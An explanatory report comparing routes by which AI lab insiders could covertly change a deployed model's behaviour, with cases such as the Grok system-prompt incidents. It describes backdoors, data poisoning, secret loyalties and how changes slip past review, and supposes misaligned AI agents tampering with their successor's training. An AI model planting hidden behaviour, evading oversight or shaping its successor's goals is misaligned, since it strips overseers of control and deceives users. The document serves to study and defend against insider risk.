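# How AI lab insiders could covertly change a model's behavior: the routes compared

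## What determines how a deployed model behaves, and where could an insider change it?

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its behavior depends on its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and on the instructions and software that a company adds when it serves the model to users. People at the company shape all of these when they choose training examples, write the programs that grade the model's work, copy finished files to servers and edit the standing instructions.

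An insider is anyone with legitimate access to a lab's systems, including contractors and executives. A covert change is a change to a model's behavior that is hidden from the people entitled to know about it. A route is a point in building or running a model where someone can change its behavior. Most of the public evidence about these routes comes from accidents, changes that a company authorized, and researchers' attack experiments, and very little comes from confirmed tampering by insiders.

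### The path from training data to users

Leading labs publish little about how they build their models, so the fullest accounts come from developers that release everything. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence did this for six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The largest has about 375 billion weights, and its development is a reasonable guide to how most models are built.

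In pre-training, the first stage, the team trained the model to predict the next token across 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. This stage used most of the computing power and gave the model most of its knowledge. Mid-training followed, on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. From then on, each stage starts from a checkpoint of the previous one, a saved copy of the weights at one moment in training. The team published 68 checkpoints for this model alone.

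Outsiders can influence pre-training without any access to the lab, because much of the training text comes from the public internet. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" placed text in public code repositories that ended up in the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and gave users a way past its safety guardrails. This is data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples to produce behavior the developer did not intend. Outsiders cannot tell whether planted text will get through the lab's filters. Insiders have better places to intervene, starting with post-training, the later training that gives a model its manner, skills and limits.

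Post-training includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer trains the model to imitate example answers. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon model for which the team assembled about 9 million such examples from 17 public datasets. The team screened them for formatting faults, excessive length and overlap with the benchmarks they planned to report, but these checks were not designed to find planted examples. Labs keep most of their post-training data private, so poisoning it generally requires inside access. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies also vet this data less than pre-training data, because they expect poisoned data to come from the internet more than from their own staff.

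Preference training instead uses records of which of two or more answers a person or a model judged better. A developer can train on these records directly through direct preference optimization, as the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes for an open model, or use them to build a reward model, which scores answers and steers later training. The judges are often not employees. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, states that the company finds workers for "preference selection" through outside data platforms. SFT data and preference data together make up one route, but they are usually separate collections, as in the training data released with *Olmo 3* (2025), so different people may look after them.

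In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A task paired with an automatic grader is called an RL environment. The K2 Team trained five separate copies of its largest model this way, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, in settings such as a sandboxed computer or a conversation with a simulated user. Rewards and environments give an insider another route to changing behavior, one that doesn't require writing any bad examples. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the choice of reward signals and their relative weighting shape the model's final behavior. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, notes that RL cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. A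 changed reward therefore works best on a tendency the model already has, even a faint one.

The order of these stages varies. Chang and colleagues started with SFT, went through six rounds of RL on reasoning, coding and tool use, and left preference-based RL until last because its reward is the easiest to game. The K2 Team ran RL first, merged the five copies into one by combining their weights, and finished with SFT. Post-training took 13.3 days, of which the merge took a few minutes. Normal post-training can therefore include wholesale arithmetic on a model's weights, with no training data involved.

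Each training stage inherits the effects of earlier stages, including anything planted there. But it also updates the same weights, so those effects may not last. In Chang and colleagues' run, the score on one software repair test fell from 67.8% after the coding stage to 65.6% in the finished model.

Next the lab chooses a checkpoint and tests it. Anthropic evaluates several snapshots from the training run and bases its conclusions on the release candidates and the trend across the run. OpenAI runs automated evaluations, has experienced staff talk to the candidate, checks it for safety, and then tries it on a small share of users. The approved version is the model and settings that the lab tested and signed off on. The stored checkpoint is a route for an insider, because anyone who can write to the file can edit the weights or replace them with another model's.

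A deployed model's behavior depends on its system prompt and serving stack as well as its weights. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company places before each user's message. The serving stack is the software and hardware that do everything from routing requests to choosing each word. An insider could change the model's behavior through either, and the effect can be considerable. When Anthropic found that its new model had become worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm, it dealt with most of the problem by updating the system prompt of its claude.ai app. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights but different serving stacks. Fable 5 has classifiers that check for requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and, in Anthropic's apps, pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A user asking about software exploits could therefore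 get very different help from the two products.

### Integrity and confidentiality

Information security distinguishes confidentiality from integrity. For AI, confidentiality means that nobody steals the weights or reads the private data. Banerjee and Aarne define integrity as an AI system being free from secret or unauthorized modifications that could compromise its behavior. They argue that confidentiality has received more attention, partly through a report by the research organization RAND on securing model weights, and that integrity has no comparable framework of threats and security levels.

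A lab can guard against theft by monitoring what leaves its network. But an insider who alters a reward or a system prompt takes nothing out, and the change may look exactly like routine work.

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity into sabotage, which makes a model less capable or less efficient, and subversion, which embeds behavior that serves the attacker. They expect ordinary benchmarks to catch most sabotage, because performance drops. Among forms of subversion, a consistent political slant is fairly easy to find by asking enough political questions, but a backdoor, hidden behavior that appears only when a particular cue (the trigger) is present, can stay dormant through testing. The most ambitious aim is a secret loyalty, which *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes as a deliberately instilled, undisclosed disposition to advance a particular actor's interests.

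Under this definition, a change is a breach of integrity if it is either secret or unauthorized. This covers a change that the chief executive ordered and nobody else knows about, as well as one that an engineer announces openly but had no permission to make.

### Four kinds of event

Real cases differ in whether anyone authorized the change, whether the people affected knew about it, and what the person who made it intended. A case's strength as evidence about covert insiders depends on these three facts.

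Malicious changes are the clearest fit here, but the rarest among public cases. The Chinese company ByteDance accused a former doctoral intern, surnamed Tian, of tampering with the code of an internal model-training project in June and July 2024 because he was angry about how his team allocated resources. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company dismissed him in August and later sued for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The previous month, a headline on Rogelberg's (2024) report, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*, had put the damage at $10 million. Tian denied wrongdoing and blamed another intern, Marketing-Interactive reported. Even by ByteDance's account, the sabotage affected a research project and none of its official projects, so little can be learned from the case about subverting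 a model that the public uses.

An unauthorized change can be well meant. Suppose an engineer sees the model give an embarrassing answer and adds a line to the system prompt without asking anyone. If that line reaches users, a malicious one could too. Such a case is therefore nearly as useful as an attack for judging a route, at least for showing whether the system allowed one person to act alone.

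In an authorized but undisclosed change, the company approves the change but doesn't tell the people it affects. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with a safeguard meant to make it less useful for building rival frontier models. According to the original system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". It could rewrite the prompt, apply steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal signals while it runs) or use a small amount of additional fine-tuning. Two days later Anthropic apologized and announced that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 instead. Its explanation, reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, was that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it, while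 a hidden one could be narrower and ship sooner.

The secrecy was only partial, because Anthropic had published the policy, but users could not see whether it had affected a given answer. The episode is good evidence that a lab believes it can build selective, invisible degradation. It shows little about detection, because critics learned of the safeguard by reading the company's own document.

The last kind is the accident, an authorized change with an unintended effect. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which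 had been holding sycophancy in check. Automated evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, and OpenAI launched the update even though some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day, and by Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong.

An accident like this can show how far a change made through a given route can reach. Here, a change in rewards passed every stage of review and went out to ChatGPT's users within about a day. Discovery took roughly three days from the start of the rollout, which is closer to a minimum for a competent covert change than to an estimate. Nobody at OpenAI was hiding anything, the people who had made the changes could help trace the cause, and the behavior was broad enough for ordinary users to encounter. With a backdoor, nearly all of those users would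 have had nothing to report. Even as a minimum, the figure comes from a single case, and published accidents are a biased sample because they include only those that somebody found.

The review's failure also doesn't prove that the same review would miss a deliberate change of another sort. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy at the time, but it might have had a good test for whatever an insider wanted to plant.

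### Before approval and after it

The biggest difference between the routes is whether the insider makes the change before or after the lab approves the model. If someone poisons the SFT data or alters a reward during training, the effect goes into the weights that the lab then tests and approves. Comparing the approved version with the deployed version, meaning the model and settings that users actually reach, won't reveal the change, because the two match. To find it, the lab has to catch the behavior in testing, find traces of it in the weights, or go back through the records of data and code.

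If someone replaces the checkpoint or edits the system prompt after approval, the approved version is still sound, but the test results no longer describe what users are getting. Comparing what is served with what was approved can detect the change. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly checking served models against a reference hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. They add that this check is much harder during training, because the weights change constantly and there is no stable reference.

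| Route | What someone would alter | When, relative to approval | Would comparing deployed with approved reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT and preference data | Example answers, or records of which answer is better | Before | No |
| Rewards and RL environments | Graders, tasks, the weighting of reward signals | Before | No |
| Checkpoint | The stored weights | Either | Only a change made after approval |
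| System prompt | The standing instructions | Usually after | Yes, if the lab approved a specific text |
| Serving stack | Routing, filters, the software that picks each word | Usually after | Only if the comparison covers software and settings |

A simple check of the weights is not enough for the last two rows. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would both pass it because they are the same file. A legitimate deployment may also fail the check. The K2 Team released 23 quantized builds (compressed copies with less precise numbers) of its six models, and each build would need its own reference hash.

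A mismatch doesn't prove wrongdoing either. When OpenAI recognized the sycophancy problem, it changed the system prompt late Sunday night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began returning users to the earlier model, which took around 24 hours. The Sunday edit was an authorized, hurried change to a live system. Labs need to be able to make such changes, and an insider would want the same ability.

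The routes differ in who can use them, who would detect the change, and how long it would last if nobody looked for it. A route might be open to a handful of engineers, a contractor who rates answers, or an executive who can overrule the controls. A colleague reviewing the change, a tester, an automated check or a user might detect it. A route that suits an insider in one respect can be worse in another. An edit to a system prompt takes effect at once, but the next edit can erase it. Poisoned training data takes longer to act and its effect may fade under later training, but if the effect survives, removing it means going back to an earlier checkpoint or training again.

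## Who inside an AI lab can reach each route?

No lab publishes a full list of which employees can change its training data, rewards, weights, prompts and serving software. Labs' published security policies, safety reports and accounts of incidents document some of this access. Outsiders have to infer the rest from what each job requires. For example, someone whose job is writing graders can almost certainly edit them, but outsiders don't know how many such people a lab has or what else they can edit.

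The kind of access a person has also matters. A release manager may be able to approve a checkpoint but not modify the file, and an engineer may have the opposite permissions. Even read access helps, because someone who can see how the lab filters its data and what it tests for knows what the lab doesn't check for.

### A map of roles and routes

The table is a best guess for a typical large lab. Job titles vary, and in a small team one person may fill several of these roles.

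| Role | Can probably change | Can probably read or approve | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside labelers | Their own ratings and example answers | Read the items assigned to them | Anthropic confirms using outside workers; the limits are inferred |
| Data staff | SFT and preference data, and the filters on them | Read whole datasets; approve labelers' work | Inferred |
| Reward and RL environment engineers | Graders, tasks, the weighting of reward signals | Read the model's attempts and scores | Inferred |
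| Training infrastructure staff | Shared training software and stored checkpoints | Read records of training runs | Partly documented |
| Release owners | Perhaps nothing directly | Approve the checkpoint and its settings | Documented at Anthropic for the final decision |
| Inference engineers | The serving stack, perhaps the served copy of the weights | Read the live configuration | Inferred |
| Product staff | The system prompt | Read user feedback; approve wording | Inferred |
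| Security administrators | Permissions, and so any route indirectly | Approve access; read security logs | Partly documented |
| Executives | Little by hand, almost anything by instruction | Approve releases and exceptions | Partly documented |

A single labeler has the narrowest access. Data staff can do much more, because they decide which of the labelers' answers to use and how much weight to give them. Users have a little influence too. Banerjee and Aarne note that where a lab trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users could push a model in a bad direction by rating bad answers highly, without inside access.

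Infrastructure staff probably have more reach than their job titles suggest, because a change to the machines and software libraries they maintain can affect any team's training runs. Some labs try to limit this reach. Anthropic's policy page (2026) still lists non-binding plans from October 2024 to set separate permissions for each role and to build research tools that give no direct access to the weights. The permissions would cover even training techniques and the settings of training runs. Under these plans, a researcher could train and test a model without being able to overwrite the weights file, but could still change the data or rewards that shape the next checkpoint.

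More people can reach a model after release than the table suggests. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on the safeguards for its model Claude Opus 4, describes exemptions that let vetted customers bypass some of the classifiers screening for dangerous requests. Someone at Anthropic must therefore be able to relax part of the serving stack for one customer, although it doesn't name the role. The 2024 plans mention adjusting the model's prompting when staff can't immediately fix a jailbreak (a way of getting past the safeguards), so safety staff, like product staff, can probably edit the standing instructions. Making such an edit may require very little seniority. xAI has blamed an unauthorized prompt edit for one public incident with its chatbot Grok.

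Some insiders don't work for the lab. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent security, including integrity verification and protection against their own insiders. A cloud provider's engineer could therefore be grouped with the lab's inference engineers.

Security administrators decide who else has access. Anyone who can grant an exception to the controls can open a route to someone the official permissions exclude. Most large companies have such exceptions, and in 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps.

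People's logins can also keep working after their official permission ends. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, describes a Beijing algorithm engineer surnamed Wang whose department had moved to a new computer cluster. The company told staff that they no longer had permission to use the old cluster, and Wang acknowledged the message. In September 2024 he logged in with his old credentials and ran a command that deleted another department's files, including its models and training data. The command affected about 89 terabytes and ran for more than 17 hours before operations staff stopped it. A court sentenced Wang to five years and ten months in prison, and his appeal failed in June 2026. He destroyed models openly rather than planting hidden behavior in them, but his case shows that a lab can't rely on its permission rules unless it also removes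 old logins.

### How Anthropic's security standard treated insiders

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, the security part of which is meant to prevent theft of the model's weights. To access the weights, an employee must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorization. The permission expires automatically.

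The standard covers "basic" insiders and excludes "sophisticated" ones, terms defined by access rather than skill. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, a basic insider has neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process the weights. A sophisticated insider has persistent access or can request time-limited access, so an engineer who can request it counts as sophisticated regardless of skill.

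Under the standard, Anthropic therefore did not commit to stopping the employees best placed to edit or replace a checkpoint. They still had to follow the access rules, so the exclusion limited Anthropic's security claims more than its security practices. The standard was about theft, so it also included no commitment to prevent tampering, even by basic insiders.

Until May 14, 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote, which Anthropic called a minor revision, extended the exclusion to everyone with access to the systems that process the weights, whether or not a state had compromised them.

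Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 as version 3.0, which introduced published safety roadmaps and risk reports. It revised the policy three more times by May 26. Anthropic mentions no change to the treatment of insiders in its public notes on these versions, but the notes are short and don't establish whether the rewritten policy keeps the 2025 exclusion.

### The ByteDance intern

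The ByteDance case is an unusually detailed public example of a junior insider who had more access than his title suggests. The intern, Tian Keyu, joined the company's commercial technology team in 2021 and stayed for three years. According to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫* (2026), by 2024 he was responsible for an image-generation project that used more than a thousand GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. Interns led many of the team's projects.

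ByteDance confirmed Tian's dismissal in October 2024 but disputed the scale of the damage. The BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project* quotes the company as saying that reports contained "some exaggerations and inaccuracies". ByteDance said he had worked in advertising technology, never in its AI Lab, and that its large language models were unaffected. It also rejected online claims that the sabotage involved more than 8,000 GPUs and losses in the tens of millions of dollars. It later demanded 8 million yuan in court, far less than the rumored losses.

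凤凰网's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), citing people inside ByteDance, reports that the company first left discipline to the intern's university. It decided to sue after he kept denying responsibility and went to the police about what he called rumors. A Beijing court accepted the case on November 25, 2024.

The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan, about $70,000, for breach of contract. It rejected the claim for 8 million yuan in damages and the demand for a public apology. He also had to forfeit all his wages, according to Bloomberg, which reviewed the ruling and is cited in 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian describes the sum slightly differently, as his three years of wages plus some of ByteDance's legal costs. He called the award fair. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in October 2026. By then, investors had put nearly $30 million into his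 new company.

The parties still disagree about what Tian did. In a podcast released on October 12, 2026, he said he had interfered with only one fellow intern's work, about five times over roughly ten days, using a script ChatGPT helped him write. He said this intern had been taking computing time from others and shutting down their programs. ByteDance's internal notice had described attacks on the team's training jobs during June and July. Former colleagues then published a statement alleging nearly five months of sabotage, from March to July, across at least two projects. They said Tian had altered software shared by the whole training cluster.

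The colleagues wrote that in the worst weeks, staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked around the clock to find out why a video model kept failing, and that Tian attended the meetings. On July 30 someone came across altered code on one machine. The machine's login records showed that only Tian and its owner had used it. The next day a colleague found suspicious files in Tian's directory.

凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) checked the online profiles of three named witnesses. All had interned at ByteDance, and two were joint first authors of the paper on the video model. They are therefore probably who they claim to be and were probably close to the events, but the profiles don't confirm the longer timeline. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to the new allegations when the article appeared.

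One of these allegations is much closer to a covert change than the sabotage is. The colleagues claim that the demo model Tian gave his team to try was really PixArt, an openly available image generator, and that he disguised the substitution. They say his own model was far from ready. The engineers who deployed the demo reportedly received it in a form they could not inspect. If this is true, one intern controlled both a major training project and the demo his managers used to judge it. Only colleagues used the demo, so this would still not be hidden behavior in a product.

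The sabotage disrupted training, and the failures sent a team looking for a cause. If the colleagues are right, it took them months to suspect a person, because crashes and strange results are common in large training runs. Once they did, they used ordinary login records to narrow the search to one person within a day or so. Someone who planted a hidden behavior would want the run to go smoothly, so colleagues would have less reason to look.

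### Executives and junior engineers

Banerjee and Aarne consider insider attacks on integrity moderately likely, though somewhat less likely than attacks by nation-states. A government could also recruit an insider. They single out executives for scrutiny because senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the internal reviews that might catch them. Control of a very capable model might also tempt them more, since the model could run influence operations or otherwise act for them.

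Much of this authority is formal. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made the final decision on whether a model's risks and safeguards allowed deployment. Before going ahead, they had to share that decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. An engineer who hides a behavior in a model is breaking rules, but if an executive orders the same change, staff may assume the company has authorized it and decided not to disclose it.

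Executives rarely edit training data or graders themselves, so they would usually need help from staff. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as precedents for concentrated power without accountability. The Volkswagen fraud needed engineers to build the software that cheated the tests. Anyone an executive brings in might refuse, or report it later. Anthropic made reporting somewhat easier in March 2026, when it published an updated policy with more channels for reporting breaches of its scaling policy and a way to ask about possible breaches informally.

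Junior researchers and engineers don't need to recruit anyone. Banerjee and Aarne point out that they have hands-on access to training pipelines, data and weights, and that their actions attract less attention than an executive's would. For example, colleagues would expect an engineer to edit a reward model regularly, but would be surprised if the chief executive asked for write access to it. There are more engineers than executives, and any engineer might have a grievance, strong political beliefs or a foreign government behind them. The legal deterrent is also uncertain. Banerjee and Aarne believe that no court has tested whether the main US computer crime law covers an authorized employee who subverts a model through legitimate access.

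The known cases, in which Tian was an intern and Wang an engineer, are weak evidence that junior staff are the greater concern. A company has much more reason to expose an intern who sabotaged its work than to expose its chief executive, who may also have the power to stop an investigation.

Whether engineers or executives are the greater concern probably depends on how good a lab's ordinary controls are. Where one engineer can change a reward or replace a file alone, engineers are the greater concern because there are so many of them. Requiring a second person to approve such changes makes them much harder for an engineer acting alone, but barely affects an executive who can choose the approver or declare an exception. Better controls on staff therefore leave executives as a larger share of the remaining risk, unless someone outside their chain of command can check on them too. In April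 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request external reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. This is the right sort of check, although a review of a risk report could easily miss a tampered dataset.

### AI agents with insider access

Labs now use AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by using tools, to write code and do research. Banerjee and Aarne cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, who reported that AI wrote all of his code contributions in December 2025. Labs don't publish which agents can write to training code or datasets, but an agent that does an engineer's work needs much of that engineer's access.

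Agents let people do more with the access they have. A product manager or executive who can't write a grader or assemble a dataset can ask an agent to do it. This weakens the protection described above, that an executive needs willing engineers. An agent might refuse, but executives may be able to use internal versions with fewer restrictions. Someone without an account could sometimes influence the agent too, by planting instructions in a document or code repository that it reads.

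An agent might also tamper for reasons of its own. Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned agents, meaning AI systems with goals their developers didn't intend, as a threat separate from human insiders. Such an agent could interfere with the training of its successor so that the new model shares its goals. Banerjee and Aarne thought the models available when they wrote probably couldn't do this but might soon be able to, and models have become considerably more capable since. They argue that a misaligned agent would have ample opportunity to tamper if a lab let agents work on training without safeguards.

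Unlike a rogue employee, a misaligned agent could also act in many places at once. The same model may run as hundreds of copies across a lab, so one flaw could affect data preparation, graders and infrastructure together, as well as the checks on that work. In 2025 Anthropic was already using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files. If copies of one model both write and review a change, the review is much less independent than it appears, even if a human is nominally responsible for both steps.

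Agents are easier to watch than people in some ways. A lab can record every command an agent runs, limit it to one directory and replay its work afterwards, none of which employees would accept. A person who uses an agent to tamper with a model also has to give it instructions, usually in writing. These records help only if the lab gives each agent its own identity. If an agent works under an employee's login, the logs will show that employee making the change, and investigators will have to work out whether the person or the agent was responsible.

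## What happens when someone changes the system prompt?

Changing the system prompt is the route with the fullest public record. Three serious incidents became public in 2025, all involving the instructions for Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. xAI blamed two of them on unauthorized edits. This route also takes the least skill, since a sentence of ordinary English can be enough.

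### How the prompt reaches the model

A language model retains nothing between requests, so each time a user sends a message, the serving software assembles one long text from the system prompt, followed by the conversation so far and the new message. The model continues that text. Post-training has taught it to treat the system prompt as standing instructions from the company. Users normally see only their own messages and the replies.

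Editing the prompt doesn't change the weights, so it needs no training. Once the servers have the new text, it applies from the next request in every conversation that the prompt covers. Restoring the old text ends the effect just as quickly. Changing the weights is much slower. In 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?*, Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta says that correcting a single false claim in a model would be time-consuming and technically difficult.

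A changed system prompt can still affect a model's answers after it is reverted. Earlier answers stay in any conversation that is still open, and the model reads them again with each new message. The model may also find public posts about those answers when it searches the web. After xAI fixed the problem that had led Grok to call itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025, users asked the newer Grok 4 for its surname. It searched the web and found the viral posts about that name, according to an xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025). xAI had to add another instruction to stop this.

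A product can also have several layers of standing instructions. In *54 posts tagged "system-prompts"*, Willison describes asking OpenAI's GPT-5 for the date through the developer interface. He had supplied no date, but the model gave the right one. He concluded that OpenAI was adding a hidden prompt, separate from any the developer wrote. Anyone looking for a changed instruction would have to check every layer.

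### February 2025: sources critical of Musk and Trump

Soon after xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, users reported that it named Donald Trump when they asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that xAI added a line to the system prompt to stop such answers. The edit was authorized, and it is a sign of how readily xAI patched its live product by changing the prompt.

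Users then found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". A user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of it, according to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the edit. According to Nolan's (2025) *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, he blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't asked anyone for confirmation. He said that Musk wasn't involved and that xAI reverted the edit as soon as users pointed it out.

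Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change, eWeek reports, so a review seems to have taken place and failed. If Babuschkin's account is right, the employee had seen negative posts about Grok's answers and made the change without authorization because they "thought it would help". xAI didn't say when the edit went live, but it probably lasted less than a week, because Grok 3 was only days old. In the posts that the press quoted, Babuschkin promised no new safeguard. He argued that the system was working as it should, because users could see the prompt.

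### May 2025: "white genocide"

On Wednesday, May 14, Grok began answering questions about baseball, television and pets with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim that Musk has often promoted. When Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent it a photo from a dog show and asked, "is this true?", it replied about attacks on white farmers, she told Newsday (2025). Aric Toler of the *New York Times* was the first to document the pattern, and CNBC and Gizmodo confirmed it, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

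xAI explained the episode late on Thursday, nearly two days after it began. It said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on Wednesday, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. This time the person had bypassed review altogether: the company's process for checking prompt changes "was circumvented", in the words of the statement quoted by Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). xAI didn't name the person. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

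The replies had stopped by Thursday, so the change lasted several hours and probably less than a day. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that someone deleted many of the replies, leaving outsiders with screenshots.

If xAI's account is accurate, this is the closest public case to a covert insider change in a product with a mass audience. One person evaded review in the middle of the night and changed what the public read the next morning. The account doesn't establish the person's motive or whether they acted alone. Public evidence neither shows nor rules out that Musk or anyone else senior asked for the change.

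Outsiders had some independent reasons to suspect the prompt. Guzdial argued that a more careful change to the weights would have affected only relevant questions and taken longer to make. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also thought the prompt was a likely cause, but he listed hasty fine-tuning and directly amplifying a concept inside the model as alternatives. The sudden start and stop fit a prompt edit best, though only xAI's records could confirm the cause.

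### July 2025: antisemitic posts

Over the July 4 weekend, xAI edited Grok's published prompt. The company instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames.

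Late on July 11, xAI attributed Grok's behavior to a code update, not to the published edit, which had seemed the obvious cause and which Willison at first blamed. According to xAI's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update was made upstream of the bot at about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7 and brought back a set of old instructions. One described Grok as not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another was to make it reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to echo extremists.

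xAI said it noticed the problem on the morning of July 8. The update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot, which puts the shutdown at about 3 PM. At least three hours therefore passed between discovery and shutdown, less than two months after xAI had promised constant monitoring. The company apologized, removed the old code, said it had restructured the system and published a new prompt. It blamed no employee and mentioned no bypassed review. On its own account this was an accident.

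Ian Bicking, quoted by Willison, doubted that a few lines of text could explain Grok's behavior, objecting that a small prompt edit could not push other companies' models into it. He may well be right that Grok's training left it unusually easy to push. On July 15, xAI brought back a prompt allowing "politically incorrect" answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, so the company apparently didn't regard that wording as the main cause.

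| Incident | What rests on xAI's word | What outsiders could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Who made the edit and why; that reviewers missed it; that Musk was not involved | The instruction, which users extracted and xAI acknowledged |
| May 2025 | The time of the edit; that it was unauthorized; that someone bypassed review | The off-topic replies, and that they stopped by the next day |
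| July 2025 | The upstream update, its timing and the lines responsible | The posts, the earlier published edit, and the bot's suspension on July 8 |

### Later cases and Grok's explanations

Later incidents seem to have had other causes. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that in July 2025 Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, although its official prompt didn't tell it to. xAI said the model had reasoned that it should match its company's views, and changed the prompt to discourage this. In August 2026 Grok posted false accusations against Musk after users exploited a loophole involving profile bios, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026). This was prompt injection, in which people without inside access place instructions in material that a model reads. The results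 can look much like those of an edited system prompt.

Grok's own explanations are poor evidence about any of these cases. In May it told CNBC that it was not programmed to promote "white genocide" (Engadget, *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*), but in another post it wrote, "I'm instructed to accept white genocide as real" (quoted in Landymore, *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants*). The "rogue employee" in some headlines also came from a Grok reply (WSVN, *A rogue employee was behind Grok's unprompted white genocide mentions*).

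The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci got Grok to produce what it called the verbatim instruction behind the May replies. In a *New York Times* essay quoted in *Grok Goes Bonkers Part 2* (Simanaitis, 2025), she warned that Grok might have made it all up. A model can copy out its prompt accurately, because the prompt is part of the text it is continuing, but it can also produce a convincing fake. Its answers about who edited the prompt or why aren't based on inside information, and Grok's can draw on theories posted on X.

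### Why users noticed, and when they might not

The May change was easy to notice because it affected unrelated conversations. Someone asking about a baseball player's salary could see that the answer was wrong without knowing anything about South Africa. Golbeck suspected that whoever wrote the instruction had made a mistake that made the response appear far more often than intended.

A narrower instruction would affect fewer conversations, and each affected answer would look less odd. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot gives ten million replies a day, and one in a thousand people who receive a strange reply complains in public. An instruction that disrupts every reply would produce 10,000 complaints a day. An instruction that affects one reply in 10,000 would produce one complaint a day, or fewer if the altered answers are on topic, and a company or a journalist could easily overlook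 that.

How quickly users find an instruction also depends on its subject. The February instruction was fairly narrow, but users still found it within days. Many of them were already asking Grok who spread the most misinformation, and they could get it to reveal the prompt. An equally narrow instruction on a subject that few people ask about would probably have lasted longer.

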